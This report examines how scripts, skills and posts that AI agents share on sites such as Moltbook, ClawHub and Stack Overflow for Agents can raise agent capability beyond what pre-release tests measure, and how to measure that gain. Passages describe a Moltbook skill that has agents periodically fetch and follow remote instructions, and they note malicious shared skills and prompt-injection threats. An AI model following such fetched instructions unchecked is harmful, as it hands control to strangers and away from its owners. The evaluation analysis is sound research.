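# How much shared scripts, skills and workarounds posted by AI agents add to tested capability

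## What agents share in public, and why test scores may leave it out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a job over many steps, such as searching files, running commands, and writing and testing a program. During 2026, several public websites opened where agents can post what they have learned and read what other agents have posted. Many of the posts are idle chat, but others contain working scripts, instructions for particular jobs, and workarounds for faults in other people's software. An agent that fetches these may succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

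Developers usually test what a model can do before they release it. Agents keep publicly sharing scripts, skills and workarounds after that, so the test scores may miss whatever capability this material adds.

### One fix, from the first agent to the second

The example comes from *cq* (2026), in which Mozilla.ai announced a service for sharing knowledge between agents. Programs send requests to online services through an interface (an API), and each reply carries a numeric code. The code 200 means that the request succeeded. Suppose a payments service limits how many requests a customer may send per minute, and suppose that for a request over the limit it still returns 200, with an error message tucked into the body of the reply. Its documentation does not mention this. (Mozilla.ai pins the behaviour on a real company, Stripe, but only by way of illustration, and it is safest to treat the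 case as invented.)

A developer now asks an agent to write a program that sends two thousand invoices through this service. The agent is built on a model, a trained network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn incoming text into outgoing text. The model cannot send a request or open a file by itself, so ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies prompts and tools, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes out a step of reasoning, picks a tool, receives its output and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the agent cannot proceed.

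The agent's first program receives two thousand replies with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The agent reports that the job is done, but only six hundred invoices have gone out. It suspects the customer data, rewrites the part of the program that handles it, and gets the same result. After a few more attempts, it prints the replies in full and finds an error message in them. It then adds a check and a pause, and the program works.

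When the session ends, the agent loses the fix. A model works from its weights, which do not change with use, and from its context window, the text it can take in at once, which starts fresh with each new task. Many scaffolds therefore keep a memory file, where the agent writes notes that the scaffold later puts back into the context. Zhu and colleagues' scaffold, SemaClaw, keeps part of this memory as a small wiki of plain text files that the user can open and correct. A note about the payments service in such a file will spare this agent the same trouble next time, but it will not help other people's agents.

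Other agents can use what an agent has learned only if it posts the lesson. Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a version for agents in June, called Stack Overflow for Agents. An agent searches the site before it starts work. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, in this case a "Today I Learned", saying what broke, what it tried, what worked and why. The site's instruction file directs the agent to show the draft to its human before publishing. When a stranger's agent begins a similar job some weeks later, it searches the site and reads the post into its context, so the first program it writes checks the body of the reply.

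The second agent may run on the same model and scaffold as the first, with only a paragraph of text added.

How much a shared post helps an agent depends on the limits the agent works under. In a product launch, Stack Overflow described an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a problem an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. This is an illustrative scenario, not a measurement, and the benefit it describes is mainly saved time and computation. An agent with an hour to send invoices would have managed without the post, but if it had only ten minutes, the post might determine whether it succeeded.

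### How an agent finds and loads a skill

The payments fix fits in a paragraph, but longer know-how is usually shared as a skill, a reusable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the format and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Many other companies' agents now accept the same folders. The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by whatever the agent needs to know about the job.

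The Agent Skills documentation divides loading into discovery, activation and execution. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) follows one skill through the process. Claude already understood PDF documents well but had limited means of altering them, and this skill lets it fill in forms:

1. When the agent starts, the name and description of every installed skill go into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. The rest of each folder stays on disk.
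2. A user asks for help with a PDF. The model matches the request to the skill's description and issues a command that opens SKILL.md, so that the full instructions enter the context.
3. Those instructions refer to a second file, forms.md, which covers form-filling. The model opens it only because this job involves a form.
4. The folder also holds a short program that lists every field in a PDF. The agent runs it without reading either the program or the PDF into its context.

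A skill can hold far more than the model could read at once, because most of the folder stays on disk until a step requires it. Whether the model opens the file depends on one or two lines of description. If they fit the task badly, the model never opens it, however good the instructions inside. The system prompt lists only installed skills, so a skill on a public website has no effect on an agent until the agent or its owner has searched for it, chosen it from the others there and installed it.

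### Where the material sits

The best-known forum for agents is Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 as a social network where agents post and humans watch. People soon found ways to post there themselves. Meta bought the site six weeks after its launch. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025.

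Moltbook itself spreads as a skill. Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the owner sends the agent a link to a SKILL.md-style file on Moltbook's site. The file contains the commands for installing the skill, registering an account, and reading and writing posts. It also contains an entry for the agent's list of periodic tasks, under which the agent fetches another file from the site and follows it if four hours have passed since the last check. New instructions can therefore reach an agent long after its owner set it up.

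Two days after the launch, Willison found plenty of "science fiction slop" but also "a ton of genuinely useful information" in a section for things learned that day. One agent described how it could now operate its owner's Android phone across the internet, and linked to a setup guide. The owner had installed the skill that allowed this, and the guide is in an online account under the owner's name. Knowledge "posted by an agent" often comes partly from a person. Stack Overflow for Agents makes this connection formal, since each agent there belongs to a human's account and draws on that human's reputation.

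Skill registries work more like app stores. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, already held thousands of skills in Moltbook's launch week, by Willison's account. Its documentation, OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, lists commands for searching the registry, installing a skill and updating every installed skill. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload skills. Automated checks scan the uploads, and moderators can hide or restore them. Ordinary code repositories also hold many skills. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers a single command that, given a repository's owner and name, installs its skills for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenClaw and many other agents.

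Some documentation services also accept notes from agents. Ng (2026), in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, describes Context Hub, which gives coding agents current documentation because models trained on old code often call interfaces that have since changed. Volunteers and Ng's own team expanded the collection from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in about a week. freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Context Hub (chub) to Build a Companion Relevance Engine* distinguishes two ways an agent can record an error it finds. An annotation stays with the agent as local memory, while feedback goes to the people who maintain the documents and benefits other agents once a maintainer has acted on it. In March, Ng described this part of the service as still at an early stage.

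Mozilla.ai's service also has a public commons that any agent can query, but when *cq exchange* announced it, nobody outside Mozilla.ai could add to it yet. An agent gains from such a collection in the same way as from a forum. But because Mozilla.ai's staff wrote or selected everything in it, a result obtained with it would be weak evidence of what agents achieve by posting to one another.

The shared pool is all the skills, scripts, records of past work and advice that deployed agents can fetch from public places at a given date. The definition includes a date because skills change. ClawHub keeps numbered versions of each skill, and an agent that updates its skills in June may be following different instructions from those it installed in May.

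### What a capability test measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give an agent a set of tasks, each with a way to check the outcome, and report the share it completes. Developers publish many of these scores to promote new models. They also run safety tests before release to find out whether a model can break into computer systems, whether it would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and how long it can work without supervision. The results help them decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add.

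A test score depends on the scaffold, tools and time the model was given as well as on the model itself, and changing any of these can change the score. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. LangChain kept the model constant and changed only the configuration of the scaffold. The share of tasks completed in Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of 13.7 percentage points (pp). This is a single benchmark, and LangChain has a commercial interest in showing that scaffolding matters. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the first configuration would have reported a score well below what the model could achieve.

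Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It can mean better prompts, better tools, a better scaffold, more computation, or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model can do with better elicitation. Nobody can observe the full ability directly, so evaluators estimate the gap by improving the elicitation and measuring how far the score rises. In LangChain's case, the first configuration left a gap of at least 13.7 percentage points on that benchmark. A public collection of skills provides some of this elicitation too, but large numbers of strangers contribute it, much of it after testing has ended.

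The date of the test therefore matters, since the agent has only the prompts, tools and documents available that day. It often lacks even the public ones, because evaluators cut off internet access to stop it from looking up answers or doing harm outside the test.

### What "uncounted" means

A model's weights stay fixed after release, but the pool of material that agents share keeps changing. (If the developer trains the model further, the result is a new model that needs its own test.) Suppose a developer tested a model in January 2026, in a sealed environment with a decent scaffold, and released it in February. By the summer, agents running on that model could search Stack Overflow for Agents, which had not existed in January. If they then completed tasks they had failed in the test, the January score would still be an accurate record of that test, but it would understate what the model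 could now do for users.

An ability is uncounted when deployed agents have it because of the shared pool and the test result the developer relies on does not include it. An item's popularity does not indicate whether it adds uncounted ability. Thousands of agents may install a debugging routine that adds none, because the evaluators' own scaffold already had one just as good. The payments fix also adds none if the agent would have worked it out within the time the test allowed.

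Test scores can later come to reflect some of this shared material. Stack Overflow offers AI labs the posts on its new site as data for fine-tuning. Once a developer has trained the next model on a posted fix, that model's test scores will reflect the fix, even if the model has no access to the site during the test. The gap between tested capability and what agents can do with shared material would then narrow a little with each new model and widen again as agents posted new material.

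Test scores almost certainly leave out some ability that agents gain from public posts, since one agent succeeding because of one post would be enough. Whether the omission is important depends on its size. It could be a fraction of a percentage point or enough to change a decision about release, and the existence of busy forums and registries doesn't show which.

There are decent reasons to expect shared material to add little to tested capability. Much of it concerns the quirks of particular products, which are irrelevant to most tests for danger. Strong models can often find a fix without help. Some of the material is wrong, out of date or malicious, and an agent that follows it may do worse than one that never saw it. But a post about an undocumented fault can give a model facts it can't always work out by reasoning, such as how somebody else's server behaves. Stack Overflow makes roughly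 this argument for its "Today I Learned" posts, and PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, from December 2026, reports that agents use these and the site's reusable design patterns more than its questions and answers. However, use is weak evidence of benefit. Measuring the benefit requires running the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks, with and without the material.

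## Stating what is to be measured

We can measure what the shared material adds by running an agent with and without it and subtracting one success rate from the other. But a deployed agent usually differs from the tested one in other ways, most often in its scaffold, so the shared material can't account for the whole gap between a developer's published score and what users see. Some notation helps to separate the causes.

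Let S(model, scaffold, pool) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes when it runs in a particular scaffold with access to a particular pool. The tasks, the scoring rules, and the time and money allowed per attempt stay the same throughout. Suppose the evaluators used a plain scaffold and no pool, while users run a better scaffold with the whole pool. The gap is then

S(model, better scaffold, whole pool) − S(model, test scaffold, no pool).

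Also measuring S(model, better scaffold, no pool) splits the gap between the test score and the deployed score in two. The rise from the test score to this new score is due to the scaffold, and the remaining rise to the deployed score is due to the pool. Another measurement, with only human-written material in the pool, separates what people's skills and documents add from the further uplift due to agents' posts.

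With invented numbers:

| Setup | Success rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Test scaffold, no pool | 30% | |
| Better scaffold, no pool | 38% | 8 pp |
| Better scaffold, human-written material | 45% | 7 pp |
| Better scaffold, human-written material and agents' posts | 48% | 3 pp |

Agents' posts account for 3 of the 18 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. Anyone who compared only those two rows and attributed the whole gap to the posts would overstate their contribution sixfold.

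The scaffold part can be much larger than 8 pp. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 pp, after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Some of that difference may be due to tools, because the scaffold that did worst also had a different web browser. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), evaluators rarely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, which requires varying the two independently on the same tasks. The pool also needs to be varied independently to separate its contribution.

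A "no pool" baseline is harder to arrange than it sounds. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without hand-written skills. Zhang and Long (2026) audited it in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and found that one scaffold, OpenHands, had listed 48 built-in skills in four of the six "no skill" runs on record. Any gain over those runs is therefore measured against a baseline that already included 48 skills.

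An agent's own memory can also contaminate the comparison if notes from one attempt carry over to the next. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts each main run with a new session, workspace and memory. The benchmark has a design and four tasks but no results yet. It also distinguishes a skill that a person has picked for the task from one that the agent must find in an installed library. A measurement of the pool gain should require the agent to find the skill itself, because deployed agents have to, and should count a failed search against the pool.

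Splitting the pool by author also needs a rule, because owners and agents often produce items together. One workable rule is to count an item as agent-posted only if an agent drafted it and no person had already published the same advice.

### The order of the ingredients

That rule gives human-written material the benefit of any overlap, and so does the table, where agents' posts come last. Suppose a person's skill and an agent's post both describe the payments fix. Whichever the evaluator adds first gets the credit, and the other appears useless. To see how much this matters, the example needs a success rate for every combination:

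| Added to the tested setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Agents' posts | 35% |
| Human-written material | 36% |
| Better scaffold | 38% |
| Human-written material, agents' posts | 38% |
| Better scaffold, agents' posts | 44% |
| Better scaffold, human-written material | 45% |
| All three | 48% |

If agents' posts are added right after the better scaffold, before the human-written material, they raise success from 38% to 44%. The posts then account for 6 percentage points of the gain instead of 3, and the human-written material accounts for 4 instead of 7. The total gain is still 18 percentage points.

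One remedy is to fix an order and state it, and the other is to average over all orders. Three ingredients can be added in six orders. Agents' posts add 3 pp in two of them, 5 pp in two others, 6 pp in one and 2 pp in the last, for an average of 4 pp. The same calculation gives human-written material 5 pp and the scaffold 9 pp, and the shares again add up to 18 pp. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members.

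*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies the method to five scaffold components, running a small model with all 32 combinations. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, tool use added 17.7 percentage points on average, while a planning step subtracted 2.9. On a set of 100 maths problems, the model scored 43% with the best three components together and 24% with all five. A component's share can therefore be negative, and a pool's share is not guaranteed to be positive.

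Adding text to an agent's context can hurt its performance just by taking up room. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate this effect from the value of the content by replacing part of a skill with neutral padding of the same length. They also use a Shapley-style average, restricted to versions of the skill that still make sense. An evaluator could treat forum posts the same way, but the number of combinations doubles with each added item, so ten items would need 1,024 setups.

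For decisions about testing, it is usually better to state the order in which components are added than to average over orders. Adding agents' posts will raise the test agents' score by 3 percentage points if they already have a good scaffold and human-written skills, and by 6 points if they have only the scaffold. The average of 4 points matches the gain in neither test, but it is a fair way to divide credit when nobody can defend one order over another.

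### Units of gain

Percentage points are easy to read, and the shares add up. But the room for improvement depends on the starting point, so an agent at 95% cannot gain more than 5 points. Gains also depend on the scoring. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), access to skills raised models' completion scores by 5.1 to 7.4 points under loose scoring, with fairly little difference between models. Under strict scoring, the gains ran from 5.8 to 19.2 points, and the models that did best without skills gained most. Much of that pattern comes from the scoring rule, but the strict scores alone could suggest that strong models make far better use of skills.

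Normalized gain corrects for the starting point by asking what fraction of the remaining failures went away:

g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

*SkillsBench* reports normalized gain (g), the rise in success rate divided by the largest rise possible, alongside percentage points. It cites a 1998 paper by the physicist Richard Hake, who used the measure to compare physics courses. If agents' posts raise success from 45% to 48%, g is 0.03/0.55, or about 0.05. A rise from 90% to 93% is also 3 percentage points, but g is 0.3.

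Gains on this measure do not add up across successive steps. The three steps in the example have gains of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05, while the whole rise from 30% to 48% has a gain of 0.26. The mean of several agents' gains can also differ from the gain computed from their mean scores. If one agent goes from 20% to 40% and another from 80% to 90%, their gains are 0.25 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.375, but the gain computed from their mean scores is 0.3. Near the ceiling, a small loss gives a large negative gain, so a fall from 95% to 90% gives g = −1.

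Neither unit captures the benefit of a post that only saves time, but cost per solved task does. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each solve 45 tasks, which is $4.44 per solved task. If agents' posts shorten the attempts so that each costs $1.60, and 48 succeed, the figure drops to $3.33. Starace ranks combinations of model and scaffold by dollars per correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plan-then-act scaffold was both the cheapest and the most accurate on the harder questions. Low cost doesn't always mean high accuracy, though, because an agent can look cheap by solving the easy tasks and giving up on the hard ones. Dong and colleagues sensibly plan to report cost next to the score instead of combining the two.

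A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR treats its published horizons as lower bounds, as Starace notes, because better elicitation could raise them. Time horizons suit improvements that help agents keep going for longer, but they suit the payments fix badly because it helps with tasks of any length that use the payments service, and with no others. Calculating a horizon from the example's success rates would also require the length of each task.

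The safest default is to report the pool gain in percentage points, with both success rates beside it. Readers can calculate g from the two rates, and a measure of cost covers the savings that these figures miss.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A more ambitious unit, the compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques applied after a model's initial training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with an estimated C′ would without it, the gain is C′/C.

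One case in the survey was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain, expressed as an equivalent increase in training computation, was therefore more than 20-fold. Most techniques in the survey gave more than a fivefold gain.

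These figures are out of date, since they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results and ran no experiments themselves. Some were clearly too high. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on maths problems, their fitted curve implied a gain of 1,200,000, which they took as a sign that the curve was wrong.

They also saw that the unit often can't be applied to agents. No amount of training lets a model act without a scaffold, so many agent tasks have no C′. They suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. For a pool, that would mean running models of several sizes in the same scaffold and finding how large a model without the pool must be to match a smaller one with it. Even then, more training may be a poor substitute for an undocumented fact about somebody's server. Extra training would hardly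 help, so the gain would come out huge even if the post were worth much less.

Later researchers mostly applied the idea to training itself. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses it to separate training techniques that help mainly at large scale from those that help at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes measuring the gain experimentally on a scaled-down GPT-2, where a gain of 2 means reaching the same prediction error with half the computation.

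Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, expressed the gain as a function of the amount of computation instead of a single number. They found that it can change greatly with scale and with the older method chosen for comparison. They also tested Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that gains don't simply multiply when techniques are combined. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the actual gain was 7.9. These techniques changed how models are trained, so the results aren't direct evidence about skills, but multiplying the gains of separate skills would probably overestimate their combined gain too.

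Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from training models to reason at length at roughly 10, with individual estimates from 1 to 100. Reasoning models also write far more text before answering, and the estimate includes the effect of that extra text. A unit whose estimates vary a hundredfold can help show whether an improvement is comparable to a new generation of models, but it can't resolve a difference of 3 percentage points.

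### Revealing an ability or supplying one

When a better scaffold raises an agent's score from 30% to 38%, the gain can mean either that the first test failed to show what the model could do or that the scaffold did part of the task. Calling the gain "elicitation" assumes the first interpretation.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) carefully defend that view. They identify the model with its trained function alone and treat prompts and scaffolds as conditions of the test, like the lighting in a room where someone is judging whether vases are forgeries. Bad light can spoil the person's performance without reducing their skill. They hold that a model has an ability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. A better scaffold therefore usually reveals an ability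 the model already had. They allow that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model, and that where to draw the line is largely a matter of convention.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is hard to fit into that picture. In the study, strong models wrote harnesses to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. The weaker model's average accuracy was 0.49 when it was asked directly and 0.91 with the best harness, with no change to its weights. Every harness forced the answers into a format the grader could read, which plausibly reveals ability, since a model may know the answer but lose the mark because of its format. But more than half the harnesses also contained code that used fixed rules to work out some answers. Where a program computes the answer, the ability belongs to the program, and a strong agent that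 posted such a program publicly would supply that ability to every weaker agent that installed it.

Many scaffolds fall somewhere between revealing a model's existing ability and adding to it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of software-repair tasks in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The best scaffolds often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. These prompts supplied part of the method, but the model still had to find and fix the bug.

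The difference is easier to test with two imaginary skills for the payments job. A method skill describes a fix that works for any program using the payments service. An answer skill contains the finished program for one customer, with that customer's two thousand invoices typed in. Both may raise the success rate equally on the original task.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes removing a scaffold to see whether the ability survives. That won't distinguish the answer skill from the method skill, because removing either one may remove its gain. Changing the task works better. Harding and Sharadin describe a model that a user has told to output 57 whatever the question. Asked for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer, but it still gives 57 when the 23 is changed to 24. A model that is really adding changes its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the wording does. Likewise,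 the answer skill fails on a new customer's invoices, while the method skill still helps. Even the method skill supplies a fact about the server, while the model supplies the programming.

Benchmark designers try to keep answers out of skills. Dong and colleagues require a skill to serve a whole class of problems and forbid task-specific constants and outputs. *SkillsBench* has a similar rule, but Zhang and Long found that it let through subtler help. One task asks for a distance in an earthquake catalogue, and the grader accepts only values within 0.01 km of its own. Three standard methods identified the same earthquake but gave distances of 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km. Only 3,878 km passed, and the skill named the map projection that produces it, while the task's instructions did not. Agents averaged 3.8% without the skill and 71.2% with it.

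In another task, the skill told agents to recalculate a spreadsheet before saving it. This is good advice, but the grader read only the stored results, so a workbook with correct formulas could fail if it had not been recalculated. A third task did not state its definition of "flood". Together, the three tasks made up 4% of the paired comparisons and 17% of the total gain. Leaving them out lowered the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 percentage points. Zhang and Long could not tell how much of the gain on these tasks came from supplying the missing rule and how much came from the rest of the skill. They have published corrected instructions so that others can find out.

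All this matters a great deal when the aim is to describe the model. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. A buyer comparing two models, or a developer asking what a model could do without its tools, needs to know whether a score overstates the model's ability, like the first student's, or understates it, like the second's. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that every such reading of a score assumes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs.

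Whether know-how came from the model's weights or from a stranger's post matters less for predicting what a deployed system can do. Someone whose invoices go out correctly has no reason to care about the source. Similarly, if a public skill contains a working answer to a harmful task and the agent can find it, the system can do the task, whatever one concludes about the model. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by including abilities specific to a deployment. For example, a man who has only memorised which vases are forgeries can still work for an auctioneer who shows him only those vases.

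A pool of shared answers raises success only on tasks that someone has already solved and posted, while a pool of methods can help with tasks nobody has posted about. To forecast how much the pool will raise success on next month's work, an evaluator has to know whether the agents are posting answers or methods.

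## Finding out what agents post and whether other agents use it

Researchers can check whether agents are posting answers or methods by reading the posts. They have read a great many, mostly on Moltbook, which lets anyone download its posts through a public API. But several things have to happen before a post raises another agent's capability:

1. The post contains correct advice that some other agent lacks.
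2. An agent that has the problem finds the post.
3. The agent loads the advice into its context.
4. The agent applies it correctly to its own task.
5. The agent keeps the advice, in a memory file or as an installed skill, or fetches it again next time.

The first four steps are enough for a single success, and the fifth makes the gain last. Losses compound, so if half of the remaining posts dropped out at each step, about 3% would complete all five.

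Public data covers posting and copying far better than loading and applying. Anyone can read a post, and a copied skill leaves a trace on GitHub, the main host for public code. But agents load and apply skills on their owners' computers, where researchers usually can't observe them.

### How much of Moltbook is technical

Moltbook had over 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks of its launch, but far fewer of them posted. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted 32,644 agents that wrote non-spam posts in the first 11 days and 6,926 in the week from 10 to 16 February. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments from about 179,000 agents between 27 January and 6 May. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) reports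 about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. These counts are a much better guide to the forum's size than the number of registrations.

Estimates of spam on Moltbook vary with the date of the sample. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), by Chen and Guan's team, classed 58% of 68,228 posts from 28 January to 9 February as spam from agents minting cryptocurrency tokens. The team's three-week study classed 18.6% of 293,197 posts as spam. Most of the spam came in a burst on 9 February, when agents posted 57,113 times. Moltbook later deleted 89% of that day's posts. Someone who downloaded the site a week later would have found only 2.1% spam.

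The share of technical posts depends on the definition. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* searched titles for words such as "build", "tutorial" and "setup" and found them in 6% of the non-spam posts. The three-week study used a different list of keywords and classed 15% to 18% as procedural. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (Huo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from an early public snapshot of 44,376 posts, of which 5,237 (12%) were already labelled "Technology". All three figures include questions, announcements and opinions as well as usable advice, so the share of posts that could help another agent with a task is probably smaller.

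Huo and colleagues also used software to group the technical posts by subject. They first removed duplicates and posts in other languages, which left 4,707 posts from the site's first three days. The largest groups were memory design (561 posts), coordination between agents (227), problems with logging in to APIs (206), the security of installing skills (203) and defence against prompt injection, which is hidden commands in text that an agent reads (189). The software could not place 37% of the posts in any group. In a separate sample of 500 posts, the most common theme was security and trust, at 27%.

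One post about memory recommends that an agent write three lines before its context fills up, giving its goal, its current state and its next step. This method could help with almost any long task, but a good scaffold may already do something like this.

Specific fixes seem to be rarer. Huo and colleagues compared Moltbook's technical posts with 5,211 posts by human developers on GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to software projects. On the same subjects, the human posts contained code, version numbers, error messages and steps for reproducing a fault much more often. An agent needs such details to recognise that a post describes its own problem. The Moltbook posts offered general habits more often than worked answers, at least in those first days. Counting code in posts can miss scripts that a post only links to.

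### Who wrote the posts

To measure what agents' posts add separately from human-written material, researchers need to know which is which, and this is hard on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent.

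Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting alone. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while occasional prompts from a person will make them uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each author's intervals by their mean, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts over fourteen days, Li treats the 15.3% who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% who scored above 1 as human-influenced.

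Li was able to check the method because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours around the start of February, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular posters had attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners wrote the posts.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts regular timing as good evidence of automation but notes that irregular timing has many causes besides human direction. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, retry after hitting a rate limit, or go silent because its owner closed a laptop. Regular timing also doesn't rule out human direction, since an owner can tell an agent to advertise something every four hours.

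*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* reaches nearly the opposite estimate, that people steered only 15% to 20% of active posters, based on posting patterns and what the agents' profiles disclosed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) records one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. That rate is strong evidence of automation, but the researchers did not verify that the accounts in their data were non-human.

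These estimates differ so much that it is safest to treat the author of any particular Moltbook post as unknown. This doesn't affect a measurement of the whole shared pool, because a deployed agent can use a good script whoever wrote it, but it undermines any claim that a gain came from agents teaching one another.

### Replies that look like learning

Some exchanges on Moltbook look a lot like teaching. For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, two researchers read 138 comments from five threads, two of them popular tutorials on skills. They classified 22% of the comments as confirming the value of the post, 18% as extending its idea and 12%, or about 17 comments, as applying it. In one of those 17, an agent said it was saving the advice to its "local learnings". The researchers had picked the threads partly for their popularity.

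The same team's *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) draws on a month of daily observation across several forums. In its best example, an agent found a weakness in a shared skill file and published a warning. Within 24 hours another agent, evidently responding to the warning, had built and shared a tool to check for the problem, and others suggested improvements. Many agents also arrived at similar memory layouts, with one file for lasting lessons, daily logs, notes on tools and a folder of skills. The team acknowledges that OpenClaw's default settings may explain part of this similarity. The researchers also ran agents on these sites, which gave them a close view but made them participants.

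In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting influence and found little. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared the agent's own posts from before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than its earlier ones, and the results looked much the same for posts chosen at random from the same day. Votes also had no visible effect on what agents wrote about.

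*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the personality in their profiles. The drift is harder to reconcile with Li, Li and Zhou's result, but the increase in posting is compatible with it, because they measured what agents wrote about and not how often they wrote.

Longer-term data mostly supports the view that agents change little. Li, Han and colleagues found that communities on Moltbook developed more distinct vocabularies over 18 weeks, but agents that stayed a long time did not start writing more like their neighbours. Instead, newcomers tended to join communities whose language they already matched, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested 20 communities, including Today I Learned, and found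 no statistically significant evidence in any of them that common words persisted more than chance would predict.

None of these studies can show whether an agent used what it read. Suppose an agent reads about the payments fix, replies that it will save the advice, repairs its owner's invoicing program, and goes back to posting about philosophy. The researchers who coded comments would count the reply as application, while Li, Li and Zhou's method would register no influence. Neither would detect the repair, and both results would be the same if the agent had written that reply and saved nothing. Neither analysis includes agents that read without commenting.

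The way agents read Moltbook probably makes it harder for them to find the right post. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers' own agents woke every 20 minutes, checked their notifications and replied to comments on their posts. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed. An agent that browses this way is likely to see a fix before it has the problem, so it must save the post or remember to search for it weeks later. By contrast, agents search Stack Overflow's site for agents when they have a job to do.

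A given post may be seen by few agents. In the three-week study, the mean number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first phase to 1.7 in the last, when more than half the posts had none. About 93% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. The API returned at most the first 100 comments on each post, so the 93% figure may be too high for the busiest threads.

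### What spread and what agents solved together

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to measure the spread of material directly, using 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents from 28 January to 20 February. They treated the spread of a two- to five-word phrase as a cascade if it appeared in posts by at least two agents, with the earliest post as the start. Of the 10,323 cascades they found, 317 (3%) concerned skills.

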